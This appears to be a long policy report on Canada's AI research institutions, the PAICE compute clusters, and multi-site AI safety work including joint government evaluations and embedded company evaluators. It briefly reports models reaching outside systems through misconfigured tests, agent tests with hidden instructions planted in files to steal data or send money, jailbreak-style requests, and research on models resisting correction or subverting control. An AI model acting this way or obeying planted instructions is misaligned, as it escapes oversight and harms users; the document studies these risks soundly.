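The compute project tested cooperation more than the chairs did, because researchers in one city can use up machine time that people in another city want. The Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE) consists of three clusters, each a group of connected processors that works as one computer. The federal money goes to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a non-profit that provides computing for the country's researchers.

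According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE)*, the Alliance shares leadership of the project with nine other organisations: CIFAR, the three institutes, two regional computing organisations and three host universities. The federal government, Quebec, Alberta and the Vector Institute contribute money.

Each institute worked with one university to design a cluster suited to its research. Amii set up a committee of researchers to advise on Vulcan, the cluster at the University of Alberta. In reinforcement learning, a program often produces its own data by acting in a simulated world, instead of learning from a fixed dataset. Ordinary processors run much of the simulation, while graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing in AI, train the neural network. Vulcan therefore needed strong processors of both kinds, and a standard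 national design might have served researchers in Edmonton badly.

The planners expected to finish most of the preparation by the middle of 2023. The evaluation gives the planned quarter and the delay for each stage:

| Stage | Planned for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Asking suppliers for information | October–December 2022 | 3 months |
| Hiring staff | October–December 2022 | 1 year |
| Inviting bids for the three systems | January–March 2023 | 1 to 1¼ years |
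| Preparing the data centres | January–March 2023 | 1½ to 2 years |
| Choosing the systems | April–June 2023 | 1¾ years |
| Allocating computing time | April–June 2023 | 1½ years |

The Alliance planned to spend about C$619,000 on the project in 2022–23 but spent nothing. The following year it spent C$1.2 million of a planned C$2.3 million. Meanwhile, large language models, the kind behind chatbots, greatly increased the demand for processors. By the time the first clusters opened, in April 2025, people in the field regarded PAICE as a stopgap.

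The number of organisations involved and the limited supply of equipment slowed purchasing. The partners then had to connect the systems and agree on how to divide the GPUs. The institutes wanted their researchers to get access quickly, but the Alliance and the innovation department had to consider the whole country and required extra steps to ensure fair access and look after the public's investment. Interviewees complained that nobody had clearly explained in advance what these requirements were or how long approval would take, which made it hard for the institutes to plan.

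Both sides had a reasonable case. An institute that loses a year of computing may lose researchers to a company with processors ready, but AI researchers elsewhere are left out if a national body hands a public machine to the nearest institute. Still, the partners could have settled the access rules before they asked for bids or while they waited for equipment. Instead, the argument over GPUs added to the delays that procurement had already caused.

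All three clusters are now running. TamIA, which serves Mila, is in Quebec City, some 250 kilometres from Montreal. Université Laval installed it in the silo of a disused particle accelerator and uses its waste heat to warm campus buildings (Université Laval, 2025). Killarney is at the University of Toronto. According to Mila's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment Clusters*, researchers now belong to one of three access tiers on each machine, depending on where they work and their supervisor's affiliation. By default, the first two tiers share 85 per cent of a cluster and the third gets 10 per cent.

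A Mila researcher is normally in the upper tiers on TamIA and the third tier on Killarney and Vulcan. From April 2026 to spring 2027, the shares for those tiers are equivalent to 143 GPUs on TamIA, 75 on Killarney and 82 on Vulcan. Researchers from elsewhere presumably share the third-tier portions, so Mila cannot count on all 300. The GPUs on Vulcan are also less powerful than those on TamIA.

The partners have built three regional computers, with some capacity for researchers from the other institutes. Each institute has a reliable supply of computing time on a machine that suits its work, and a researcher in Montreal can still run a job in Edmonton. However, the arrangement does not give anyone a computer three times as large. The 300 GPUs would be a little over 1 per cent of the 24,000 processors in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer.

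It is also unclear how open the clusters are in practice. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada invites applications from anyone in Canada whose research is on AI or uses it, but Mila's guide says the machines are reserved for CIFAR's chairs and that other users should ask a professor to add them to an allocation. Mila may only be simplifying the rules for its own staff and students, but a researcher without a connection to an institute could easily conclude that applying was pointless.

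In November 2025 the federal government announced C$42.5 million, more than its whole budget for PAICE, for another AI system at the University of Toronto. The university's computing centre, SciNet, expected to install it in the first half of 2026. Timothy Chan, a vice-provost at the university, said the system would let academics train models with billions of weights, which Canadian universities had not been able to do before, according to BetaKit's *Feds commit $42.5 million to expand AI compute infrastructure*.

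### Whether the researchers stayed

The government created the chairs programme mainly to attract and keep leading scientists, but one ranking suggests that Canada lost ground while the programme was growing. ISED cites figures from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, on where the most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5 per cent worldwide) work. According to these figures, Canada had 10 per cent of them in 2019, second only to the United States. By 2022 it had 3 per cent and ranked sixth.

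The evaluators attribute the fall to Canada's research capacity growing more slowly than other countries'. That can be true of the field as a whole. But a country whose share of the elite group falls from 10 to 3 per cent keeps the same number of people in it only if the worldwide group more than triples, which is a lot to expect in three years. Some of the fall may also be noise, since so narrow a group can change considerably between rankings.

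In the same period the programme grew from fewer than 50 chairs to more than 100. Canada's share still fell, but it might have fallen further without the programme. Testing this would require following chairs and comparable researchers over several years and recording who left. In the survey, 61 per cent of the chairs who replied had considered a research post abroad, either alone or alongside other posts in Canada. These chairs had other options and chose Canada, but this is only a hint that the programme helped, because a survey of current chairs misses people who considered the same options and left.

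Edmonton is a clearer success. Sutton told Hemmadi that the University of Alberta had grown from about 10 core AI faculty to 35 in five years. He credited federal and provincial support, and said that Edmonton might otherwise have been a backwater. Sutton benefited from that support, so he is not a neutral source, but the number of professors is easier to check than a general claim about competitiveness. The growth suggests that a public programme can build a strong research group in a city that would probably not win a competition to host a single national laboratory.

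Scientists can stay in Canada while foreign companies benefit from their work. Louis Têtu, who ran the Quebec software company Coveo, objected that foreign companies took too much of the return on Canada's spending. By 2022 Hinton worked with Google, Bengio with ServiceNow and Sutton with DeepMind. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, answered that the researchers still published their work, so anybody could use it. Her argument is stronger for basic research than for engineering knowledge that companies don't publish.

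In July 2025 the institutes and CIFAR told the government that the competition had become harder. They named professors who had left Canadian universities for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT in a proposal that Hemmadi obtained through an access-to-information request (*AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, 2026). Two of those three employers are universities, so high pay at AI companies does not fully explain the departures. The proposal was also a request for money, and its examples do not show the rate at which people leave.

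The institutes and CIFAR asked for C$434 million:

- C$186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036
- C$108 million for work with businesses
- C$75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' companies
- C$65 million for administration and operations

They also warned that from the end of March 2026 Canada would be unable to recruit more AI researchers through the programme. This is largely because the second phase ends in 2031 and a chair lasts five years, so an appointment made after 2026 would extend beyond the funding. A ten-year programme can therefore promise full five-year awards only during its first half. Academics often look for new posts a year in advance, so doubts about renewal start to affect recruitment even earlier.

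The government did not include the request in its November 2025 budget and instead announced a wider review of the strategy. The 42 awards followed in May 2026. Strome told The Logic that the promise of a new strategy had been enough to keep the programme going, and that the programme would have been in trouble if the government had stopped discussing AI.

### What the 2026 strategy changes

In June 2026 the government published a new strategy, *AI for All*, which keeps the three institutes and calls for increasing the number of chairs to nearly 200. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the current number at 130, while University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* puts it at 143. The lower figure may leave out former chairs or the newest ones. The planned increase is therefore about 55 to 70 chairs.

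At the average value of the May awards, 200 chairs would cost nearly C$23 million a year. CIFAR's allocation from the second phase averages C$20.8 million a year and must also cover its other research and training programmes. The expansion therefore needs substantial new money, and the government must commit funds beyond 2031 to offer full five-year awards.

The institutes will also get C$130 million for commercial work, more than the C$108 million they requested. Part of it will pay for entrepreneurs to work at the institutes as "founders in residence". Ministers want the institutes to turn more research into Canadian companies. This answers Têtu's complaint but adds to the demands on institutes that already divide their time between science and services. Another C$50 million goes to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

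The government also plans "missions", projects with measurable targets that bring researchers, companies and public services together. The first will spend C$200 million on health. Missions let the government steer research in a way the chairs programme does not, because a researcher who joins one accepts a shared goal and may have to meet a deadline.

Canada plans to build a public supercomputer by 2031 for both researchers and smaller companies, whereas PAICE's three clusters mainly served academics. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada put the federal investment at up to C$705 million, more than 17 times the federal budget for the PAICE clusters, and the government opened applications in April 2026, according to Education News Canada (2026). The evaluators had urged the government to learn from PAICE by making approval steps and timelines clear to partners from the start. Access rules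 will be harder to agree on than they were for PAICE because companies will be among the users.

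## AI safety programmes that already work across several sites

Canada also funds AI safety research through CIFAR. Canada belongs to an international network of government institutes that test AI models together, and it contributes to a British-led fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Each of these programmes has had to coordinate safety researchers who work for different employers, though none is a single laboratory.

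### Canada's research programme

ISED leads the research programme that CIFAR administers for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for the work (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In 2025 CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects. Ten received C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two, "Solution Networks" on AI's bias against dialects and on protecting courts from AI-generated content, received C$700,000 each (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*).

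CIFAR added 12 projects in early 2026. If they all run for the maximum of two years, the grants announced since the programme began will total about C$4.8 million, less than a fifth of its budget. That total excludes administration and anything the programme pays the three national institutes directly.

The federal institute sets the broad priorities, which are synthetic content, alignment, safer design, the behaviour of complex AI systems and the governance of risk, and researchers propose their own projects within them. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's co-directors, from Mila and Vector, said at the outset that they would concentrate on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival.

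CIFAR's 2025 competition for social scientists and humanities scholars, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Applicants had six weeks to submit a plan of at most seven pages. The programme's Research Council and outside experts scored each proposal. Potential effect on society counted for 35 per cent of the marks, originality and significance for 25 per cent, the applicants' record and the project's feasibility for 15 per cent each, and a mix of disciplines for 10 per cent. Winners must report after a year and again at the end, and present their work at an annual meeting.

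Grant recipients may spend no more than 20 per cent of a project's costs on compute, or C$14,000 a year from a full grant. That is enough to survey people who talk to chatbots, but too little to train large models.

CIFAR expected to fund up to six of these projects and chose eight. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists them with their members. The other four projects of early 2026 are Canada's part of the British-led fund. Half of the 12 include someone affiliated with Mila, Vector or Amii, and the rest are based at universities such as Waterloo, Toronto and British Columbia, so the money reaches well beyond the three institutes.

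The CIFAR programme does much less to connect its sites. None of the 12 projects lists members of two national institutes. Five of the eight social-science teams work within a single university, and each of the four alignment projects lists only one researcher. CIFAR gives applicants marks for mixing disciplines and offers to introduce social scientists to computer scientists, but it gives no marks for working with researchers in another city. The two Solution Networks, the programme's largest grants, do link researchers at different universities.

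Few results have been published so far. Davidson highlights a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. She also describes a system, still in development, to help civil-society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and a studio at Mila that works on the risks of companion chatbots. Her figures for the first year (more than 55 experts, 12 projects and C$2.4 million) measure activity rather than findings. The first ten grants ran into 2026, so judging them fairly would require looking at what the researchers published after that.

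The June 2026 strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million, according to *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026). That is nearly twice the research programme's original budget, but it is for the whole institute, which also takes part in international tests, so CIFAR's share may be much smaller.

The programme most resembles the arrangement among Canada's AI institutes, because a coordinating body funds scientists who work for universities. It lacks the five years of funding that the chairs provide. A professor can use C$70,000 a year to add a safety project to existing work, but is unlikely to rebuild a research group around it.

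### A network of government institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a notice from the British technology ministry (DSIT). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

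The network has published three joint tests:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, all anonymous |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, cyberattacks | Fraud, leaks of private information, cyberattacks |
| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | 10, for harmful requests | 9, for fraud and leaks |
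| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with some reruns by Australia and Japan | Singapore, United Kingdom, European Union and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

The pilot is the only case in which several institutes independently put the same questions to the same model and published their scores side by side. It is therefore the best evidence on whether separate teams can produce comparable measurements, even though its tasks had little to do with danger.

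### The pilot and a six-point gap

In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent while the American team scored 96.4 per cent, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

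The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to how each program extracted the final answer. A program could mark the model wrong on a problem it had solved correctly, either by cutting it off before it finished or by missing the number it gave. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, compared with Britain's 94.8 per cent.

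Even these scores differ slightly. The British team recorded 5.2 errors per hundred questions and the American team recorded 3.6, and their margins of error don't overlap. This gap matters little in a school mathematics test, but in a safety test that counts rare failures, it would mean that one institute reported about 44% more failures than the other.

The reading test produced a larger gap for a different reason. It includes questions that the text cannot answer, to check whether the model makes something up. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team spent more time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 82.7 in the American test.

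The teams had deliberately varied their instructions to see how much difference it made, so the gap between their scores was not a mistake. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a determined user could achieve. A regulator who wants to know the worst a model could do needs the second kind of measurement. Institutes that have not agreed on which kind they want will get different results, however carefully they work.

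The pilot was also an easy case because the model was public, the teams met every week, and a program could mark the answers to both of these tests. Many safety tests can't be marked this way, as the network found when it moved on to tests involving harmful requests.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

For the language test, members translated more than 6,000 requests from English into nine other languages, or checked machine translations of them. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore used its own software to put all the requests to the two models. A third AI model assessed the responses, and speakers of each language then checked its assessments.

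In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human annotators found, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. An AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

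Because one institute ran the main test, differences in software could not distort the comparison between languages, but differences between the human annotators still could. In one case the model gave similar answers in English and French about how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to be unsafe. Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80 per cent of mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in what the model wrote. The rest may have come from the annotators.

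Some disagreements have no correct resolution. Canada's team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* came out of copyright in 2016. A request meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright was therefore harmless in Canada, though it might not be elsewhere. Sites in several countries can detect such problems better than a laboratory in a single country, but they cannot always produce one score that is valid in every country.

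Japan and Australia reran the test in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether different computing set-ups changed the results. Vij and colleagues report that preliminary runs in those languages and in English were consistent enough for them to use a single run per language. This suggests that chance variation was small, but it is a weaker check than the pilot because the teams shared their settings from the start.

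The network also tested how well Mistral Large could carry out cyberattacks. Britain ran these tests, using 40 public tasks and a French set of 13,000 prompts, and attempted each one ten times. Members then all examined the records with Inspect, a British software tool. Agreeing on the instructions and software beforehand saved them time reconciling their results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

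### Tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out a task using tools such as email or a web browser. Nine members, all except the United States, took part in the agent test. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

To test for fraud and leaks, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked for something plainly criminal. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. France contributed tasks from an existing collection, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

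*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A more capable model could therefore score higher without being any more cautious.

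Two AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The annotators also disagreed among themselves about what was safe, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions for each task before testing begins. In the network's earlier language test, Japan's annotators could see the AI judge's verdicts before giving their own. The network improved this procedure for the later test, in which Singapore kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet.

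France and South Korea ran variations on the main test. France rewrote the AI judge's instructions and tried them on a different model. South Korea ran one of the agents at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tasks that may have been the AI judge's mistake.

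Britain, Australia and the European Union ran the cyberattack tests on two other models. They first used identical settings to check that their systems were consistent, and then each varied different settings, such as the temperature, the tools or the limit on how much text a model could produce. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit led to almost no extra successes, and after five attempts at each task, further attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty. The choice of task collection mattered far more than any setting.

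These results are encouraging for a laboratory with several sites, because they suggest that teams do not need to match every detail. But they come from two models that solved few of the harder tasks, and a more capable model might make good use of the extra text. The design measures how much each setting matters, but it does not show how far three institutes' results would differ if each chose all its settings independently.

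Faults in the simulated computers were harder to control. The models ran into them in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, according to *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. These faults may have lowered the models' scores, although the models could still have solved the tasks in other ways.

The summary also appears to name the wrong model, attributing a decline at higher temperatures to Model F, whereas Seah and colleagues attribute it to Model E. Both models are anonymous, so an outside team cannot rerun the test to find out which attribution is right.

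### Comparable results and independent ones

After the pilot, the network made its measurements more comparable mainly by letting a few institutes run them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what every member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any exercise, although both translated material, judged responses and analysed results. Kenya's own fraud tasks ran on Singapore's system and were scored under Singapore's rules.

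Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute the ability to conduct one. They acknowledge that the records cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. One could also defend the arrangement as an ordinary division of labour, like that of EMBL, where the Rome site edits genes for scientists at other sites and nobody expects the Hamburg site to do the same.

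That defence is weaker for safety tests, where a second team is useful partly because it may catch the first team's errors. If Singapore had run the pilot's mathematics test alone, a score of 89.9 per cent would not have looked wrong. Singapore corrected the score because two other institutes had run the same test and got different results. If one site ran every test, it could still make such errors, but there would be no differing results to reveal them. A distributed laboratory could keep both benefits if one site ran the full test and another independently repeated a sample of it.

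The network most resembles ELLIS, because each government employs its own staff and decides how much to contribute, and no central body can order a member to take part. But its members have worked together more closely than many ELLIS researchers need to, since they split single experiments between them and had to agree on the rules.

It lacks a common budget and a regular programme of tests. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, keep settings and scoring comparable, and record results. The guidance deals with the problems the pilot exposed. To find out whether it solves them, several institutes would have to follow it separately and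 compare their scores.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs over 100 technical staff and funds research elsewhere through the Alignment Project. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). That averages about £450,000 a project, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million.

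The partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, British research agencies, charitable funders and four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They can contribute grants, computing time or investment in start-ups. The project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, but a few teams with large experiments could use much of it. Recipients can also get credits for using companies' models over the internet.

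The institute cannot give orders to the researchers it funds, so it has most of its influence before they start. Proposals must address one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, or how to design systems that do not try. This brief is narrower than that of Canada's chairs, who may work on any kind of AI.

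Once a project is under way, the institute's alignment team can help shape the work and provide an experienced researcher to discuss problems with, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. This advice could be as useful as the computing time to a physicist or statistician new to the field, and a funder without its own researchers could not easily offer it.

The fund's projects include four in Canada. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, wants to estimate how often a language model fails when failures are extremely rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of a thousand conversations will almost certainly miss it, and two models with very different risks will look equally safe. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists it. In Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game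 theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents, and Yonatan Kahn is using simulated physics data to study how models learn.

Each Canadian project receives C$165,000 through CIFAR's safety programme for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Canada can therefore join an international research agenda while spending its contribution on scientists at home. Most of EMBL's member states find it harder to point to local benefits because they host no site. The disadvantage of Canada's arrangement is that good proposals from countries whose governments don't contribute depend on money from the other partners.

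Company money poses a different problem. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total, and the research could show that its models, or those of other contributing companies, are unsafe. The institute leads the project and has an outside advisory board, which should limit direct interference. But Adan and colleagues warn that researchers who depend on a company's resources may avoid findings that could put future support at risk, even if the company never asks them to.

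So far the evidence of success is mainly the money raised and the projects chosen, neither of which measures progress on alignment. The size of the fund shows that governments and companies will pay into a shared programme, and the number of projects shows that researchers outside the main AI companies will accept the money. The Canadian grants were new in February 2026 and last at least a year, so it is too early to expect much from them.

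The Alignment Project most resembles CIFAR's role in Canada, but with a stronger central scientific staff and a more specific agenda. It doesn't offer renewable awards, as CIFAR does to its chairs, or core funding, as EMBL does to its group leaders. The institute first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it planned other academic grants. A researcher who moved into alignment because of the first round may have to leave the field when the grant ends, unless another funder shares the institute's priorities.

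## What AI safety research needs that these institutions did not have to supply

Biologists at EMBL can usually obtain the mice, proteins or DNA sequences they want to study. The most capable AI models belong to companies, which decide who may examine them, so a safety laboratory would have to negotiate for access. It would also have to guard dangerous material, run some experiments on a single large computer, and keep up with products that change every few months.

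### Research that open-weight models allow

Teams can do much safety research without any company's permission, because they can study an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the results. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

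Four months matter little to a team studying how deception arises inside a model, or whether a new training method reduces it. Even small models have such faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked on ten such faults, mostly in open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Teams in six cities could download the same model and check one another's results without asking its developer.

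The delay is more serious for a team that wants early warning of a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a closed model gained a new hacking skill in January, researchers who relied on open-weight models might have to wait until July or August to study it, when customers could already have been using the closed model for months.

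Some questions also concern one company's model or conduct, so a similar model from elsewhere cannot answer them:

| Question | What researchers need | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|
| How does a known fault arise inside a model? | An open-weight model | Any site |
| Does a training method reduce the fault? | An open-weight model and enough compute to retrain it | Any site, or one with a large cluster |
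| What can a released model do? | Access over the internet | Any site |
| What could a model do before its release? | The unreleased model, perhaps without its safeguards | Wherever the company allows |
| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training data and saved copies of the model from different stages | Mostly company premises |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Internal records, code and conversations with staff | Mostly company premises |

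### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 two companies promised to give this last group of researchers access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

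Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

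A METR report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research soon tested the arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competing developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

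In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

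The fourth organisation, the non-profit Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access. OpenAI also pays for compute and supplies devices and a workspace, but Transluce takes no fee. The team may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. A full version of the findings goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

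Transluce acknowledges that this is not comparable to an employee's access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such checks were a central purpose of the September proposal, so the pilots may produce useful research and still fall short of the pledge.

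These agreements would be difficult for a distributed laboratory to staff from a distance, because the evaluators work on company premises with company equipment and both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. A laboratory whose sites were all in Europe and eastern Canada would have to open an office nearby or send people for weeks or months at a time. Short assignments would suit the OpenAI pilots, but Anthropic's continuing arrangement would be easier to staff with people who live there.

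EMBL faced a similar choice when it put biologists beside Hamburg's synchrotron. But the synchrotron's operator has no stake in what the biologists discover, whereas an AI company has a large stake in what evaluators conclude about its models. Confidentiality would also separate the evaluators from their colleagues. An EMBL scientist in Hamburg can describe a failed experiment to a colleague in Heidelberg, but an evaluator inside OpenAI might have to withhold the most useful details from the rest of the laboratory.

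Outside reviewers can challenge a company's argument without an employee's access, provided the company shares the right documents. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used non-public material that Anthropic had shared. METR concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

All this access depends on the companies' consent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. Such a law could put a public laboratory in a much stronger position, but only if the law let someone other than the company choose the evaluators.

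### More sites to guard

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Nobody can recall the copy, and whoever holds it can run the model without the developer's monitoring or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A site that stores a frontier model's weights therefore needs controlled rooms and networks, vetted staff and people who watch for intruders at all hours. Six such sites need six sets of these protections, even if some have only a few researchers.

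If every site holds a full copy of the protected material, a thief needs to get into only one. If each of six sites independently had a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real sites would share software and passwords, so one mistake could expose several of them at once, and the smallest site might have the weakest defences.

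Tests of dangerous capabilities also require safeguards to contain the model. A team that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks has to confine it to simulated targets. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that misconfigured tests had let models reach outside systems. Some incidents took place in a partner's infrastructure, and Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to take on security obligations, according to the company blog Waxell. A laboratory that ran such tests in six cities would have to meet those obligations in each city.

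A laboratory that uses open-weight models doesn't have to protect the weights from theft, because they are already public. It still has to configure its tests carefully, because a capable open-weight model can do as much damage from a badly configured test as a secret one can.

EMBL and ELLIS, by contrast, are used to working openly. Anyone can access EMBL's databases online, and ELLIS researchers publish their results. This openness helps hold both institutions together, because scientists at distant sites can discuss all their work and start joint projects without a security officer's approval.

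A safety laboratory could keep these habits for research on open-weight models, but not for a company's private weights or for questions that reliably get dangerous instructions out of a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, and some of it is commercially sensitive. A public laboratory would share the first concern and would probably have to accept the second as a condition of access.

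The restrictions would slow ordinary cooperation. A postdoc shared between two sites might have clearance at one but not the other. EMBL's scientists in Hamburg complained about needing central approval for one kind of study. In a laboratory that tested frontier models, similar delays could affect the most urgent projects.

Keeping the weights at one site and letting researchers elsewhere send instructions to it would reduce the number of copies. But an attacker could get in through any remote account, so the other sites would still need good security, though less than a site with its own copy.

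### Experiments that need one large computer

Compute is easier to share between cities, as long as each experiment is small. In the study by Chen and colleagues, training in a typical trial took about 30 minutes on one processor. The study scored roughly 150 methods for each fault, or about 75 hours of processor time for training per fault. Any of the institutions in Europe or Canada could provide that, and 20 teams could run such trials in 20 places.

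A large training run is different because its processors must work in step. Each does part of the calculation, and none can continue until they have combined their results. This happens many thousands of times, so slow links between cities would hold up the whole run.

Imagine a laboratory with 12,000 processors. It could put 4,000 in each of three cities or all of them in one. The number of jobs it could run at once would depend on their size:

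| Processors each job needs | Jobs on three clusters of 4,000 | Jobs on one cluster of 12,000 |
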